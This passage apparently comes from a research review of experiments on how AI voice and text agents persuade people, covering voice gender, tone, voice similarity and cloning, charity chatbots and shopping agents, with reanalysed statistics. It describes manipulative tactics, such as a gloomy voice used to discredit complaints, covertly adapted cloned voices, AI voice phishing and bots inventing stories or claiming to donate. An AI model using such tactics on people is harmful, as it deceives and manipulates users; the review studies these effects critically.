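The published paper, *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (2023), reached the same conclusion from five experiments with 6,103 adults. The advantage held whether the choices were hypothetical or had real consequences.

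Speech may also change how people feel about something without changing what they believe. When 592 people heard or read headlines about bad events in various places, listeners found the places less appealing as travel destinations than readers did, but they were not detectably more likely to believe the headlines. This result was less certain than the others (p = .029).

Two more studies favour speech. According to a literature review by Leschanowsky and colleagues, Geipel and colleagues (2023) found that people had a more positive attitude to a new technology when they heard about it than when they read about it. *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behaviour* (Flavián, Akdim and Casaló, 2023) compared a voice assistant's recommendations with written consumer reviews, and later researchers cite it as showing that voice is more effective. But shoppers may trust an assistant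 more or less than a fellow customer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of speech.

### A recipe with branded ingredients

In *Is voice really persuasive?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022) found almost no difference in persuasion between a voice assistant and a text assistant. Their analysis covered 450 Dutch adults who were asked to get a pasta recipe from a virtual assistant. Five of the recipe's eleven ingredients were branded. Some people typed and read, some spoke and listened, and some spoke and listened with a transcript on the screen.

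| Average result | Text (203 people) | Voice (113) | Voice with transcript (134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human-like the assistant seemed, 1–7 | 4.20 | 3.59 | 3.84 |
| Mental effort, 1–7 | 3.11 | 3.49 | 3.41 |
| Awareness of an attempt to sell or persuade, 1–7 | 4.55 | 4.29 | 4.54 |
| Brands recognised afterwards, out of 5 | 2.36 | 1.61 | 2.66 |
| Attitude to the brands, 1–7 | 5.00 | 4.84 | 5.05 |
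| Intention to buy, 1–7 | 4.19 | 4.21 | 4.30 |

Ischen and colleagues found that the text assistant seemed more human than the voice assistant, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that readers could imagine a human-like partner, while the synthetic voice, a standard one in the Chrome browser, reminded listeners that they were talking to a machine. A current neural voice might not have this effect.

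The paper also reports that the text assistant's more human-like impression improved attitudes to the brands and intentions to buy. After statistical adjustment, text scored 0.63 points higher than voice on human-likeness, and each extra point was associated with 0.51 points more intention to buy. Multiplying the two gives text an advantage of about 0.32 points. But the rest of the difference between text and voice favoured voice by about 0.25 points, leaving little overall difference in intention to buy. The link between human-likeness and intention to buy is also only an association, since people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated everything higher.

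Another of the paper's conclusions, that voice makes people more alert to persuasion because it takes more effort, has little support in its data. Voice required 0.40 points more effort than text after adjustment, and each point of effort was associated with 0.12 points more awareness. The extra effort would therefore account for only about 0.05 points of awareness on a seven-point scale. Average awareness was slightly lower with voice alone than with text, though not reliably so.

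The clearest difference was in memory. People who only heard the recipe recognised fewer brands than people who read it, whether or not they also heard it. In her thesis, *Persuasive agents*, Ischen (2022) identifies brand memory as the only persuasive outcome on which text beat voice. A company that wants customers to remember its brand later at the supermarket might therefore do better with text.

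The experiment probably makes voice look more persuasive than it is. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but far more people in the voice groups dropped out or failed the entry requirements. The researchers excluded anyone who could not recall the assistant's recommendation. This was necessary for measuring memory of the brands, but it may have removed many of the people for whom listening worked badly, some of whom a shop would lose as customers. The remaining groups also differed in how familiar they were with virtual assistants, and the statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for this.

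### Requests for personal data

People were less willing to accept an app's permission request when they heard it than when they read it. Before their experiment on the speed of a single word, Leschanowsky and colleagues had 343 British adults read or hear a request from an imaginary ride-hailing, fitness or recipe app. The requests had the same three levels of intrusiveness as in the later experiment. Participants rated how likely they were to accept on a scale from 0 to 100.

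The second column below gives a rough estimate, based on the test statistics, of how often a randomly chosen reader would be more willing to accept than a randomly chosen listener, with ties split evenly. A figure of 50% would mean no difference. The calculation assumes groups of about equal size.

| Request | Reader more willing than listener | p-value | p-value corrected for three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
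| Low intrusiveness | about 61% | .039 | .117 |
| Medium intrusiveness | about 64% | .014 | .042 |
| High intrusiveness | about 55% | .424 | 1 |

After correction, the difference was statistically significant only for the medium request. The result for the low request was similar and narrowly missed the threshold, so the negative effect of speech may not be limited to medium intrusiveness. The pattern also fits a general reluctance to accept spoken requests, which matters less when the app asks for so much that most people would refuse anyway. Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that the content of the most intrusive request may have mattered more than how the app presented it.

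Listeners did not find the requests detectably harder to understand or more intrusive. The researchers suggest that spoken requests are unfamiliar and that people feel less in control of them. Some listeners wanted a written version or a link to more information, and one said the AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all". *How to Communicate With AI Agents*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, similarly reports that people prefer to share information with a human by voice but with an AI agent by text. They see text as the more authentic way for a machine to communicate.

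### A voice fitted to the listener

The results may be mixed because many synthetic voices weren't good enough. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) tested this explanation in an experiment with 212 people, using an agent that recommended a camera. The agent used text, a standard synthetic voice, or a voice whose prosody matched what the user already knew. For example, if a customer has asked for a camera under 300 euros, such a voice might stress the model's name, which is new to her, but not the price limit, which she has just mentioned.

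People who heard the fitted voice had a better attitude to the brand than people who read the text. They also found the agent more human-like and its recommendation more personal, and these perceptions statistically explained the difference in attitude. The paper reports no such advantage over the standard voice, so the result doesn't establish that the fitted prosody itself made the agent more persuasive. With about 70 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so a smaller difference between the two voices could easily have gone unnoticed.

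The result suggests that a well-designed voice can do better than text on at least one measure. It also weakens any general claim about voice based on the browser voice that Ischen and colleagues used.

### Tests with language models

These experiments mostly used short, scripted messages. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations in which GPT-5 argued against people's views on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. In the audio group, 24 people could speak to GPT-5 and hear its replies.

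Moore and colleagues found that both text and audio changed people's opinions more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did (p < .001 for the standard text group and p = .002 for audio). This shows that a spoken agent can persuade, but not whether speech persuades more or less than text, because they compared each group only with the control group. The smaller p-value for text doesn't mean text was more persuasive, since p-values also depend on the size of the groups and how much people's answers vary.

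The researchers would have learned little even from comparing the audio group directly with the standard text group. With 24 people in the audio group and 32 in the text group, they could reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The audio group could also read the arguments in a transcript. And the researchers recruited some groups at different times, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

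In 2024, OpenAI ran a much larger test of spoken persuasion for its GPT-4o system card, studying the political preferences of more than 3,800 Americans. Audio clips by GPT-4o had 78% of the effect of clips by humans, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were close to zero. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as low for voice and as just reaching medium for text.

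Those ratings don't show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing. The text test compared the model with professionally written articles on selected political topics, while the voice test used human speakers and measured party preferences. The model could look worse in speech simply because the human speakers were more persuasive than the human writers. The voice test is also too old to show how persuasive current voices are. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it formally tracks, so it had less reason to repeat the comparison with newer models.

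A more useful experiment would have one current model present the same arguments in speech to one group and in writing to another, with no transcript for the listeners, and measure people's choices as well as their opinions. It would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in choices around 50%.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments gave people different tasks. Mariadassou and colleagues' participants chose between a recommended option and other options. Ischen and colleagues' participants rated their attitudes and intentions, with no competing brands to choose from. In the permission study, the app recommended nothing, and people could protect their data by saying no. Speech might make people more likely to follow a recommendation without making them like a brand more or trust an app with their data.

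One reason speech could persuade more than writing is that it disappears. Mariadassou and colleagues tested this by showing a written recommendation one word at a time, with each word vanishing shortly after it appeared. According to Reese, people followed the vanishing text as often as the spoken recommendation. The researchers believe that vanishing information creates urgency, so people act on it while they still can. This test is better evidence than a questionnaire about how human the agent seemed, because the researchers changed whether the words disappeared, which they thought was responsible for the effect.

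But spoken options are also harder to compare than written ones. *Not-so Easy Listening*, a paper with fifteen experiments on voice shopping, attributes the effect of speech to this difficulty. Shoppers who hear several options have to hold them in memory, so they distinguish between them less well than shoppers who read them. They choose the recommended item more often, but they also put off choosing more often. Urgency alone would not explain the delays, since people who feel pressed to act should decide sooner. Both explanations could still be right, with some listeners rushing to take the recommendation and others putting off the choice because comparing is too hard.

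For a shop, the delays could cancel the benefit. Suppose 90 out of 100 readers buy headphones, and 40% of those buyers choose the recommended pair. The shop sells 36 recommended pairs. If only 70 out of 100 listeners buy headphones but half of them choose the recommended pair, it sells 35. In a study of completed purchases alone, speech would appear to make the recommendation more persuasive, although the shop sold one fewer recommended pair and 20 fewer pairs in total.

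Refusing a permission is also similar to putting off a decision, since a listener who isn't sure what an app will do with her data can decline now and perhaps change her mind later. Such delay would fit the lower acceptance of spoken requests, but the inability to reread can't be the whole reason, because Leschanowsky and colleagues let people replay the audio as often as they liked. Discomfort with the voice or a weaker sense of control may have mattered more.

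The evidence on whether voice takes more mental effort than text is mixed. Ischen and colleagues found that voice took somewhat more effort, and the transcript barely reduced it. They suspect that the extra effort came from speaking to the assistant, not listening to it. If so, experiments in which people only listen may underestimate the effort of a real voice conversation. But Leschanowsky and colleagues cite a study in which people searching for information found speech less effortful than text. Voice may be easier than text when someone wants one fact, and harder when the answer is a long list.

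Social presence, the feeling of dealing with a person, explains less than its popularity suggests. It might explain why people liked the brand more with the fitted voice. But it can't explain why people followed an audio recommendation more than a handwritten one that seemed more human. Speech also doesn't always create social presence, as the browser voice showed.

### How much an agent can say in five minutes

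If persuasion depends on the amount of information, pace matters too. According to research cited by Leschanowsky and colleagues, people remember spoken information best at around 180 words a minute. An agent speaking at that pace delivers 900 words in five minutes. In the same time, an adult reading at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for English non-fiction, gets through 1,200 words, a third more.

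If an agent made one factual claim every 30 words, those extra words would contain ten more claims. In the political text experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.17 to 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale. Text would therefore gain about 1.7 to 3 points, assuming that the claims caused the persuasion and that people absorb them equally well from speech and text.

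The calculation changes when the customer replies, because most people speak much faster than they type. Suppose she speaks at 150 words a minute and types at 40, and the agent always answers at once. If her replies total *w* words in five minutes, the agent has time for 900 − 1.2*w* words in speech and 1,200 − 6*w* in text.

| Customer's words | Agent's words, spoken | Agent's words, written |
|---|---|---|
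| 0 | 900 | 1,200 |
| about 63 | about 825 | about 825 |
| 100 | 780 | 600 |
| 150 | 720 | 300 |

A text agent can therefore say more than a spoken one until the customer contributes about 63 words, after which the spoken agent can say more. If the customer contributes 100 words, the spoken agent has room for 180 more words than the text agent, or six more claims at the same density. By the same estimate, those claims would be worth 1 to 1.8 points. An agent that persuades by supplying information would not necessarily lose that advantage on the phone, at least when the spoken and written conversations last equally long.

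A spoken agent would have to deliver the information differently, however. The unrestricted agent that beat expert human persuaders wrote 294 words per message. Such a message takes about 74 seconds to read at 240 words a minute and 98 seconds to hear at 180. Few callers would listen that long without interrupting, so a spoken agent would probably have to spread the same claims over several shorter turns. A reader can skim a long message for the part that interests her, which saves time, but she may never read some of the claims.

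Listeners also forget some of what they hear. In the recipe experiment, people who only listened recognised about a third fewer brands than people who read. If facts persuade because people weigh and remember them, speech could lose much of what it gains from faster replies. If people instead take a long list of facts as a sign that the agent knows its subject, forgetting the details would matter less, and a fluent series of claims could persuade nearly as well in speech as in writing.

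## Does it matter whom the voice sounds like?

Almost any voice sounds like a man or a woman, younger or older, cheerful or glum, and more or less like the listener's own. People who call a shop's agent therefore can't avoid imagining its age and gender, as they could if they were typing to it. A company that uses a voice agent has to pick an identity for it, even if the agent only reads out prices.

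Research on human speakers suggests that whom an agent sounds like may matter. Cinar and Kıbrıs asked people to vote between candidates who differed only in the pitch of their voices. The lower voice tended to win, especially when both candidates were men. Women with deeper voices also won about 70% of the vote in mock elections for a school board or a parent-teacher association, according to Scientific American's *Deeper-Voiced Women Have Election Advantage*. But in money games described in PsyPost's *Voice pitch influences who we trust with money*, listeners preferred higher-pitched partners of either gender and sent them more money.

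These listeners were choosing a person, which is different from accepting an argument. Someone might prefer a deep-voiced mayor without finding deep-voiced people more convincing about school budgets.

### Phone calls about defence and aid to the poor

The largest experiment with talking machines appeared in *PNAS* in 2026. Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues had AI agents with male- or female-sounding voices phone about 4,300 American adults and argue about politics. They wanted to know why women often have less political influence than men. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes two explanations. Role congruity theory holds that people expect men to be authorities on subjects such as defence and crime, and women on subjects such as health care and aid to the poor, and give less weight to a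 speaker who doesn't fit those expectations. The other explanation is that men and women talk differently, for instance in how tentatively they phrase things.

These explanations are hard to separate with human speakers, because even trained actors struggle to suppress gendered habits of speech in a live conversation. The phone agent's cascaded design solved most of this problem, because GPT-4o received a transcript of the participant's words and wrote its reply from the same prompt whichever voice would read it aloud. The voice could still affect the wording indirectly, since a participant who was ruder to a female voice would give GPT-4o different words to respond to. But that would also be an effect of the voice, so the comparison is still fair.

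Participants first answered three questions each about spending on defence and on aid to the poor: whether it does more harm or good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it strengthens democracy. Busby and colleagues combined each set into one score, then assigned people at random to a topic and a voice, balancing the groups by gender and party. According to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a summary of the paper in the Russian newspaper Век, the calls lasted two to three minutes and used 14 synthetic voices with various accents. The agent asked for the person's opinion, then gave several arguments for the opposite one. People knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, but the agent didn't repeat this during the call.

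On average, the calls moved opinions towards the agent's side. Male and female voices did not differ significantly in how far they moved them.

With this many people, that result rules out a large difference. If half the participants heard each kind of voice, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.06 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, or 1.5 points on a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25. If the estimate was close to zero, a true gap of more than 1.5 points would therefore be unlikely. Even if the estimate only just missed statistical significance, the gap would probably be no more than about 3 points. For comparison, an instruction to use facts and evidence added 2.26 points in the largest text experiments. The use of 14 voices also makes the result more convincing, because when a single voice represents each category, as in the flight-booking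 experiment, a quirk of that voice can look like an effect of the category.

The topic made more difference than the voice. People changed their views more after a call about defence than after one about aid to the poor. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so differences between the people in each group probably don't explain this. But the topics differ in more than their gender stereotypes. For example, participants may have known less about the defence budget, or GPT-4o may have had better arguments about it. Women also tended to change their views more than men. That difference is harder to interpret because researchers can't assign a listener's gender at random, and the women may have started with less fixed opinions.

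Busby and colleagues' result doesn't show that human men and women would be equally persuasive with the same arguments, because people who know they are talking to software may apply gender stereotypes to it less than they would to a person. The result also may not extend to requests for money, since the study measured opinions and nobody on the calls had to vote, sign or pay. *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) cites evidence that an AI's gender can affect people's willingness to donate.

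### Did female voices pay a penalty for some positions?

An early summary of the phone experiment, BYU's *The Sound of Persuasion*, also reports no overall difference between the voices, but adds that there were "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. A female voice calling for more defence spending would presumably be one example. Male voices were not penalised in this way. A conference abstract by Preece, *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, repeats these claims in the same words.

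The penalty is much weaker in the published paper. Век describes a small drop in persuasiveness, in some situations, when female voices defended positions that people associate with men. This finding came from an exploratory analysis of separate groups and needs further testing.

The more cautious version is easier to defend, because the experiment's estimates are far less precise for any one position than for the voices overall. The table gives approximate margins of error for the difference between male and female voices, assuming even splits. Adjusting for people's opinions before the call, which the table does not do, would narrow every margin.

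| Calls compared | People per kind of voice | 95% margin, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | about 2,150 | ±0.06 |
| One topic | about 1,075 | ±0.08 |
| One side of one topic | about 540 | ±0.12 |

There are four positions to test, for and against spending on each of the two issues. Even if the voice never mattered, testing each position separately at the 5% level would give about a 19% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference (1 − 0.95⁴).

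The overall result also limits how large the penalty could be. Suppose female voices were 0.1 standard deviations less persuasive than male voices in half of the conversations and equally persuasive in the rest. The overall gap would be 0.05, which the experiment could miss. A penalty of 0.3 in the same half would produce an overall gap of 0.15, which the experiment should have easily detected unless female voices had a similar advantage in the other conversations. A campaign that switched to a male voice for certain issues would therefore probably gain little.

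A voice suggests more about a speaker than gender. Another BYU project, the *LLM Voice Pilot*, compares voices that also differ in race, accent and nationality, and persuasiveness is one of the outcomes it measures.

### Age and mood in a shop

In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine using a voice assistant to check reviews of household products. Each person heard short reviews in one type of synthetic voice, which was male or female, sounded like someone in their twenties or forties, and was either neutral or emotional. The emotional voices were cheerful for good reviews and sad or frustrated for bad ones. The researchers also made voices meant to sound 60 to 70 years old, but dropped them because listeners in pilot studies had trouble telling their age.

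Pias and colleagues found that positive and neutral tones persuaded people, as did middle-aged male voices and younger female ones. They describe effects on "purchase decisions", but participants only rated how persuasive the assistant was and how likely they were to buy. For a companion paper, *Building Trust Through Voice* (Pias, Freel and colleagues, 2024), the same 335 people rated how attractive the voice was and how much they trusted the assistant. Participants made no choices or purchases for either paper.

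The cheerful voices read only good reviews and the gloomy voices read only bad ones, so comparing the two also compares praise with complaints. A fair test of tone compares each with a neutral voice reading the same kind of review. In the companion study, people did not find cheerful voices detectably more attractive than neutral ones, but they found gloomy voices less attractive. They also trusted bad reviews less when a gloomy voice read them.

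A dishonest shop could therefore have its agent read every complaint accurately but in a miserable voice, so that customers would take the complaints less seriously. Several participants associated a flat delivery with objectivity, and one said the neutral voice "was giving more factual statements, rather than opinions". In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the emotional voice also made a review less credible.

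A happier voice may help when the agent gives its own recommendation instead of reading someone else's. Pias and colleagues mention an experiment by Torre and colleagues in which people playing an investment game trusted a voice agent more when they could hear a smile in its recommendation.

There is less evidence for the effects of age and gender. Middle-aged male voices and younger female voices were more persuasive, so neither gender had a general advantage. Only about 84 people heard each combination, and a comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. The researchers also made the voices sound older or younger by changing their pitch and pace, so listeners may have responded to those changes without thinking about the speaker's age.

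In the companion study, neither age nor gender had a significant effect on trust, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The part of the effect on trust explained by the voice's attractiveness was 0.18 for tone, 0.10 for gender and −0.09 for age. The last two had standard errors of 0.06, so the true figure for gender could plausibly be zero or as large as the one for tone. The phone experiment had more than twelve times as many participants and is much better evidence that a voice's gender makes little difference, at least to political persuasion.

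### A voice like the listener's own

A voice might also persuade because it resembles the listener's. The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* describes a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in which Kimberly Hyun and colleagues studied this. They focused on timbre, the character of a voice apart from its pitch and loudness, and measured it with methods from voice-recognition software. Such software typically turns a recording into a list of numbers and treats two voices as similar if their lists are close. Hyun needs less than ten seconds of speech to analyse a voice this way.

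The researchers first analysed more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, an American television programme where entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Entrepreneurs did better with investors whose voices were more like their own. The researchers probably counted each pairing of an entrepreneur with an investor as a separate pitch, since a weekly programme with about four pitches an episode would have shown well under 2,000 in 14 seasons.

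The researchers then studied more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where speakers address a crowd instead of a few investors. Campaigns did better when the speaker's voice was closer to the average voice of the intended audience. The university's account gives the benefit to the "success rate" as hundreds of dollars per contributor, which is hard to interpret because a success rate isn't measured in dollars.

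Both results are correlations, and people who sound alike are often alike in other ways, such as gender, age and the region where they grew up. An investor might favour an entrepreneur with a familiar background even if the pitch came in writing. On Kickstarter, teams with bigger budgets may hire narrators with conventional voices and also make better products.

Hyun and colleagues' four experiments are better evidence that the resemblance itself matters. Participants listened to advertisements and trusted the speaker more when the voice was similar to their own or sounded familiar. But their trust ratings don't show whether the voice affected their decisions. The software used to measure similarity may also have picked up signs of gender and accent as well as timbre, as voice-recognition systems usually do. If the similar voices were more often of the listener's own gender, for example,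 that could account for some of the extra trust.

Hyun's explanation is that people are less wary of a voice that sounds familiar. If so, a similar voice should help especially when an argument is weak, because less wary listeners look for fewer faults. An experiment on vaccine misinformation gave the opposite result.

### Misinformation from an assistant with a matching personality

According to a release from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, Eugene Cho Snyder and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to a voice assistant whose personality resembles their own. They surveyed 401 people online about how extroverted they were and whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19. The participants then heard an assistant give misinformation in response to questions about the vaccine, such as who should not get it. The extroverted assistants spoke faster, louder and at a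 higher pitch than the introverted ones.

The researchers gave one group an extroverted or introverted assistant at random. A second group chose from five voice personalities. A third group believed the researchers had matched the assistant to their personality, but the assignment was random.

The researchers expected people to believe misinformation more readily from an assistant like themselves. Instead, 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants said afterwards that they would get vaccinated, and 25 of those 41 had heard an assistant with a similar personality. NJIT reports that half of the unvaccinated people with a matching assistant changed their minds, which implies that about 28% of the others did.

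| Assistant's personality | Unvaccinated listeners | Said they would get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the listener's | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Not similar | 58 | 16 (28%) |

The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 40. Chance alone would not often produce a gap this wide in a single planned comparison. But the researchers had not predicted this result, and it is based on about a quarter of the participants. If just three people with a matching assistant had answered differently, the gap would no longer be statistically significant.

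It's also unclear how many of the 41 changed their minds. The initial survey asked about vaccination status, and some unvaccinated people may already have intended to get the vaccine. Matching wasn't fully random either. Most participants preferred extroverted assistants, so in the group that could choose, those who got a similar one were probably mostly extroverts. They may have differed from introverts in their willingness to be vaccinated, regardless of which assistant they heard. Participants also only stated their intentions in an online survey, and some may not have gone on to get vaccinated.

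S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that people listen more carefully to an assistant like themselves and therefore notice when it is trying to persuade them. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's model, but the model could also have explained the expected result, since people might use likeness as a shortcut instead of weighing the arguments. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to have matched and unmatched assistants make both strong and weak arguments. If likeness makes people think harder, it should help the strong arguments and hurt the weak ones. If it lowers their guard, it should help the weak arguments most. Sundar says the study needs to be replicated before anyone applies its findings.

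### What cheap voice cloning adds

Until recently, a company that wanted to sound like its customers could only hire speakers who resembled large groups of them, but a synthesiser can now copy an individual's voice. Gómez García (2026), a professor of signal processing at the University of Granada, writes in *Cuando un desconocido tiene la voz de quien más quieres* that a few seconds of recording are enough to fake anyone's voice, and that listeners can't tell the copy from the original by ear.

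When a customer asks a voice agent for headphones, it receives a few seconds of her speech. It could use them to answer in a voice partway between its usual one and hers, similar enough to seem familiar without her recognising it as her own. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* raises the possibility that companies will personalise their marketing this way. The product, the price and the arguments could stay the same for everyone, so customers who compared what the agent had told them would find no difference.

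Hyun and colleagues' results are a reason to worry about voices adapted to resemble each customer, but they don't show that such voices would sell more headphones. A good test would measure real purchases and use each adapted voice twice, once for the customer it was designed to resemble and once for another customer chosen at random. Every voice would then appear once as a match and once as a mismatch, so differences in sound quality would cancel out. With about 1,090 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of customers who buy. If the Kickstarter correlation reflects a real effect of the voice, a company might not need anyone's recording, because one average-sounding voice would have some of the same effect on a whole audience.

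Copying the voice of someone the listener knows works differently. Nautilus describes how a woman named Del Mastro wired $5,400 to a man after he played her a recording in the panicked voice of her daughter, Sarah, who was at work and knew nothing about it. The recording gave her false evidence that Sarah was in trouble, so it could work even if Del Mastro didn't find the voice pleasant or similar to her own. If Sarah had been in trouble, paying might have been reasonable. The fraud depended on Del Mastro recognising her daughter at once, whereas a marketer's adapted voice would work best if the customer never noticed the resemblance.

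A fraudster can also succeed with a stranger's voice. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* summarises an experiment on scam calls by Heiding and colleagues. The best predictor of whether people would comply was how persuasive they found the caller, whether they took the caller for a human or an AI. However, the same people rated the caller's persuasiveness and decided whether to comply, so someone who had already decided to comply may have rated the caller as persuasive for that reason.

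## Which wordings, timings and orders of options change decisions?

A company that has picked a voice for its agent still has to decide what the agent says and when. In the political experiments, the best-tested way to make the wording more persuasive was to supply more facts. A company can also change how the agent presents the same fact, and each change takes one line in a prompt. For example, the agent can state a fact about a pair of headphones in a hopeful or a gloomy sentence, before or after the customer decides, and first or last in a list.

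### Gloomy and cheerful agents

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested eight styles of text agent on 360 people in the EU and the UK who had given to charity before. Each style had a different combination of traits, one from each of three pairs. GPT-4o wrote the messages of "Alex", a fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity. After chatting with Alex for three minutes, people decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

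The table gives the instructions for each pair and how often a separate group of 193 people recognised the intended trait. The last column gives the p-value for the difference in donations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Traits | Instructions | Recognised | Difference in donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic or pessimistic | Tell success stories and keep up hope, or dwell on loss and death and never mention hope | 89% | p = .053 |
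| Authoritative or submissive | Make statements and say "we", or apologise, hesitate, ask questions and say "I" | 59% | p = .68 |
| Rational or emotional | Cite statistics and research, or tell personal stories full of grief or joy | 74% | p = .16 |

The eight agents did not differ significantly in how much they raised (p = .07). Pessimistic agents tended to raise more than optimistic ones, the opposite of what Genç and colleagues had predicted before collecting data. This tendency is weak. It explains about 1% of the variation in donations, and correcting for the three pairs of traits would raise its p-value to about .16. The researchers mostly describe it with caution, but they write once in their discussion that people donated "significantly more" to pessimistic agents.

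The effect on impressions was clearer. People rated the pessimistic agents 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence, and felt considerably less cheerful after talking to them. Genç and colleagues suggest that a less trusted agent might raise more because people gave money to relieve the bad mood it had put them in. Their data don't obviously support this, because people gave about €0.52 more for each extra point of good mood. But people rated their mood after donating, so giving may already have cheered them up.

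An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), found a difference in the opposite direction. In it, 344 people talked to an optimistic or pessimistic agent for a similar charity, again with a virtual €10. The optimistic agent raised €5.42 on average and the pessimistic one €4.82, a difference of €0.60. The 95% confidence interval runs from about €0.17 in the pessimistic agent's favour to €1.37 in the optimistic agent's (p = .08).

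The two results almost cancel out when weighted equally (combined p of about .90), although either experiment alone might lead a fundraiser to change the agent's mood. Genç and colleagues think that pessimism may work differently depending on the other traits, but they found no significant interaction between the traits in how much people gave. The simpler explanation is that the agent's mood has little average effect on donations. Both experiments could reliably detect only differences of about €1 or more, so they could have missed a smaller effect that might still matter to a charity with many donors. The money was also virtual, so participants may have given more freely than they would with their own.

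Before the chat, some people in the earlier experiment also saw an AI-generated picture of a polar bear with two cubs, in either peaceful or alarming surroundings. People who saw no picture gave the most, and significantly more than those who saw the alarming one (p = .01). According to a Rotterdam School of Management summary of research on ordinary charity appeals, they raise the most when text and picture match in tone, whether hopeful or bleak. *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* reports no such benefit from matching, but with fewer than 60 people for each combination, it could easily have missed one.

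The experiments provide even less evidence about authority. Only about 24% of the people who talked to an optimistic, submissive agent recognised it as submissive, perhaps because cheerful language sounds confident. People also had trouble recognising rational agents that were pessimistic. A designer who asks for a hesitant agent may therefore get one that most people don't see as hesitant. The comparison of rational and emotional agents has a different problem. The prompt told each agent to invent suitable data or stories, so the two kinds of agent differed in their claims as well as their style.

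### Named strategies in requests for money

Before language models could hold persuasive conversations unaided, researchers tried to build agents from a list of human persuasion techniques. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) collected 1,017 typed conversations in which one online worker asked another to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. Of those asked, 54% gave something. The researchers then labelled the sentences in 300 of the conversations by strategy, using seven types of appeal and three types of question.

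| Appeal | What the persuader does |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Cites the charity's record or credentials |
| Logical | Gives reasons and evidence that a donation will help |
| Emotional | Arouses empathy, anger or guilt |
| Self-modelling | Promises to donate too |
| Foot in the door | Asks for a small amount first, then for more |
| Personal story | Tells of someone's own experience of giving or receiving |
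| Donation information | Explains how to pay and how much |

Persuaders asked about the charity, the other person's opinion of it, and that person's life, such as whether they had children. Credibility appeals made up 30% of the strategic sentences, while personal stories made up less than 4%. But Wang and colleagues let the persuaders say what they liked, so these figures show which techniques people found easy to use. Persuaders might also have saved a technique for someone who was already hesitating, which would make the technique look ineffective.

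Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, built the list into an automated agent and tested it on 790 people, who could donate up to $2 of real pay. The agent made its appeals in a fixed order, beginning with credibility, emotion and logic, so the experiment can't show whether one appeal works better than another. The researchers varied only the agent's opening questions and its label, "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". According to Genç and colleagues, the main finding was that people who thought the agent was human had a higher donation rate. But the researchers could randomly assign only the label, not what people believed, and someone who enjoyed the chat and meant to give anyway may have been more inclined to believe that Jessie was a person.

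The agent drew its appeals from the earlier human conversations, including promises to donate and a story about a brother who had swapped birthday gifts for charity. Such statements are false when software repeats them as its own, though they may have been true for the people who wrote them.

The petition experiment by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues provides better evidence on named strategies. A mixture of strategies got more signatures than information alone, so a charity that wants an effective script has more reason to combine appeals than to look for a single best one.

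### Comments on a choice the customer has already made

A voice agent can use timing as well as information, for example by remarking on the cholesterol in a dish after the customer has ordered it. Dubiel and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Impact of Proactive Feedback on User Perception and Reflection* with an agent called Food Genie. Thirty people at the University of Luxembourg each ordered three meals from it, choosing between two options for every course. A hidden researcher selected the agent's replies.

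The agent made no comment on the first meal. For one of the other two, just after the person picked a dish, the agent told them unprompted that it was high in cholesterol and asked whether they wanted to reconsider. For the other, it waited until the person had chosen all three courses and then offered feedback. If they accepted, it told them that a dish was high in salt and asked whether they wanted to reconsider.

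Both kinds of comment led people to listen to the options again and reconsider more often than with the silent agent (p < .01 for the offered comment, p < .001 for the unasked one). The two comments did not differ detectably in how often people then changed their order (p = .153). People also took about 0.7 seconds longer to answer after the unasked comment and about 0.6 seconds longer after the offered one, though the second difference could easily be due to chance.

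The experiment gives stronger evidence that a comment makes people pause than that asking permission makes no difference. The two comments differed in timing, in the nutrient they mentioned, and in whether people had agreed to hear them. Thirty people are also too few to detect a modest difference in changed orders. The comparison with the silent agent has problems too, because that agent always came first and asked only whether people wanted to update their choices. Some of the extra listening may have come from the commenting agents' more pointed question.

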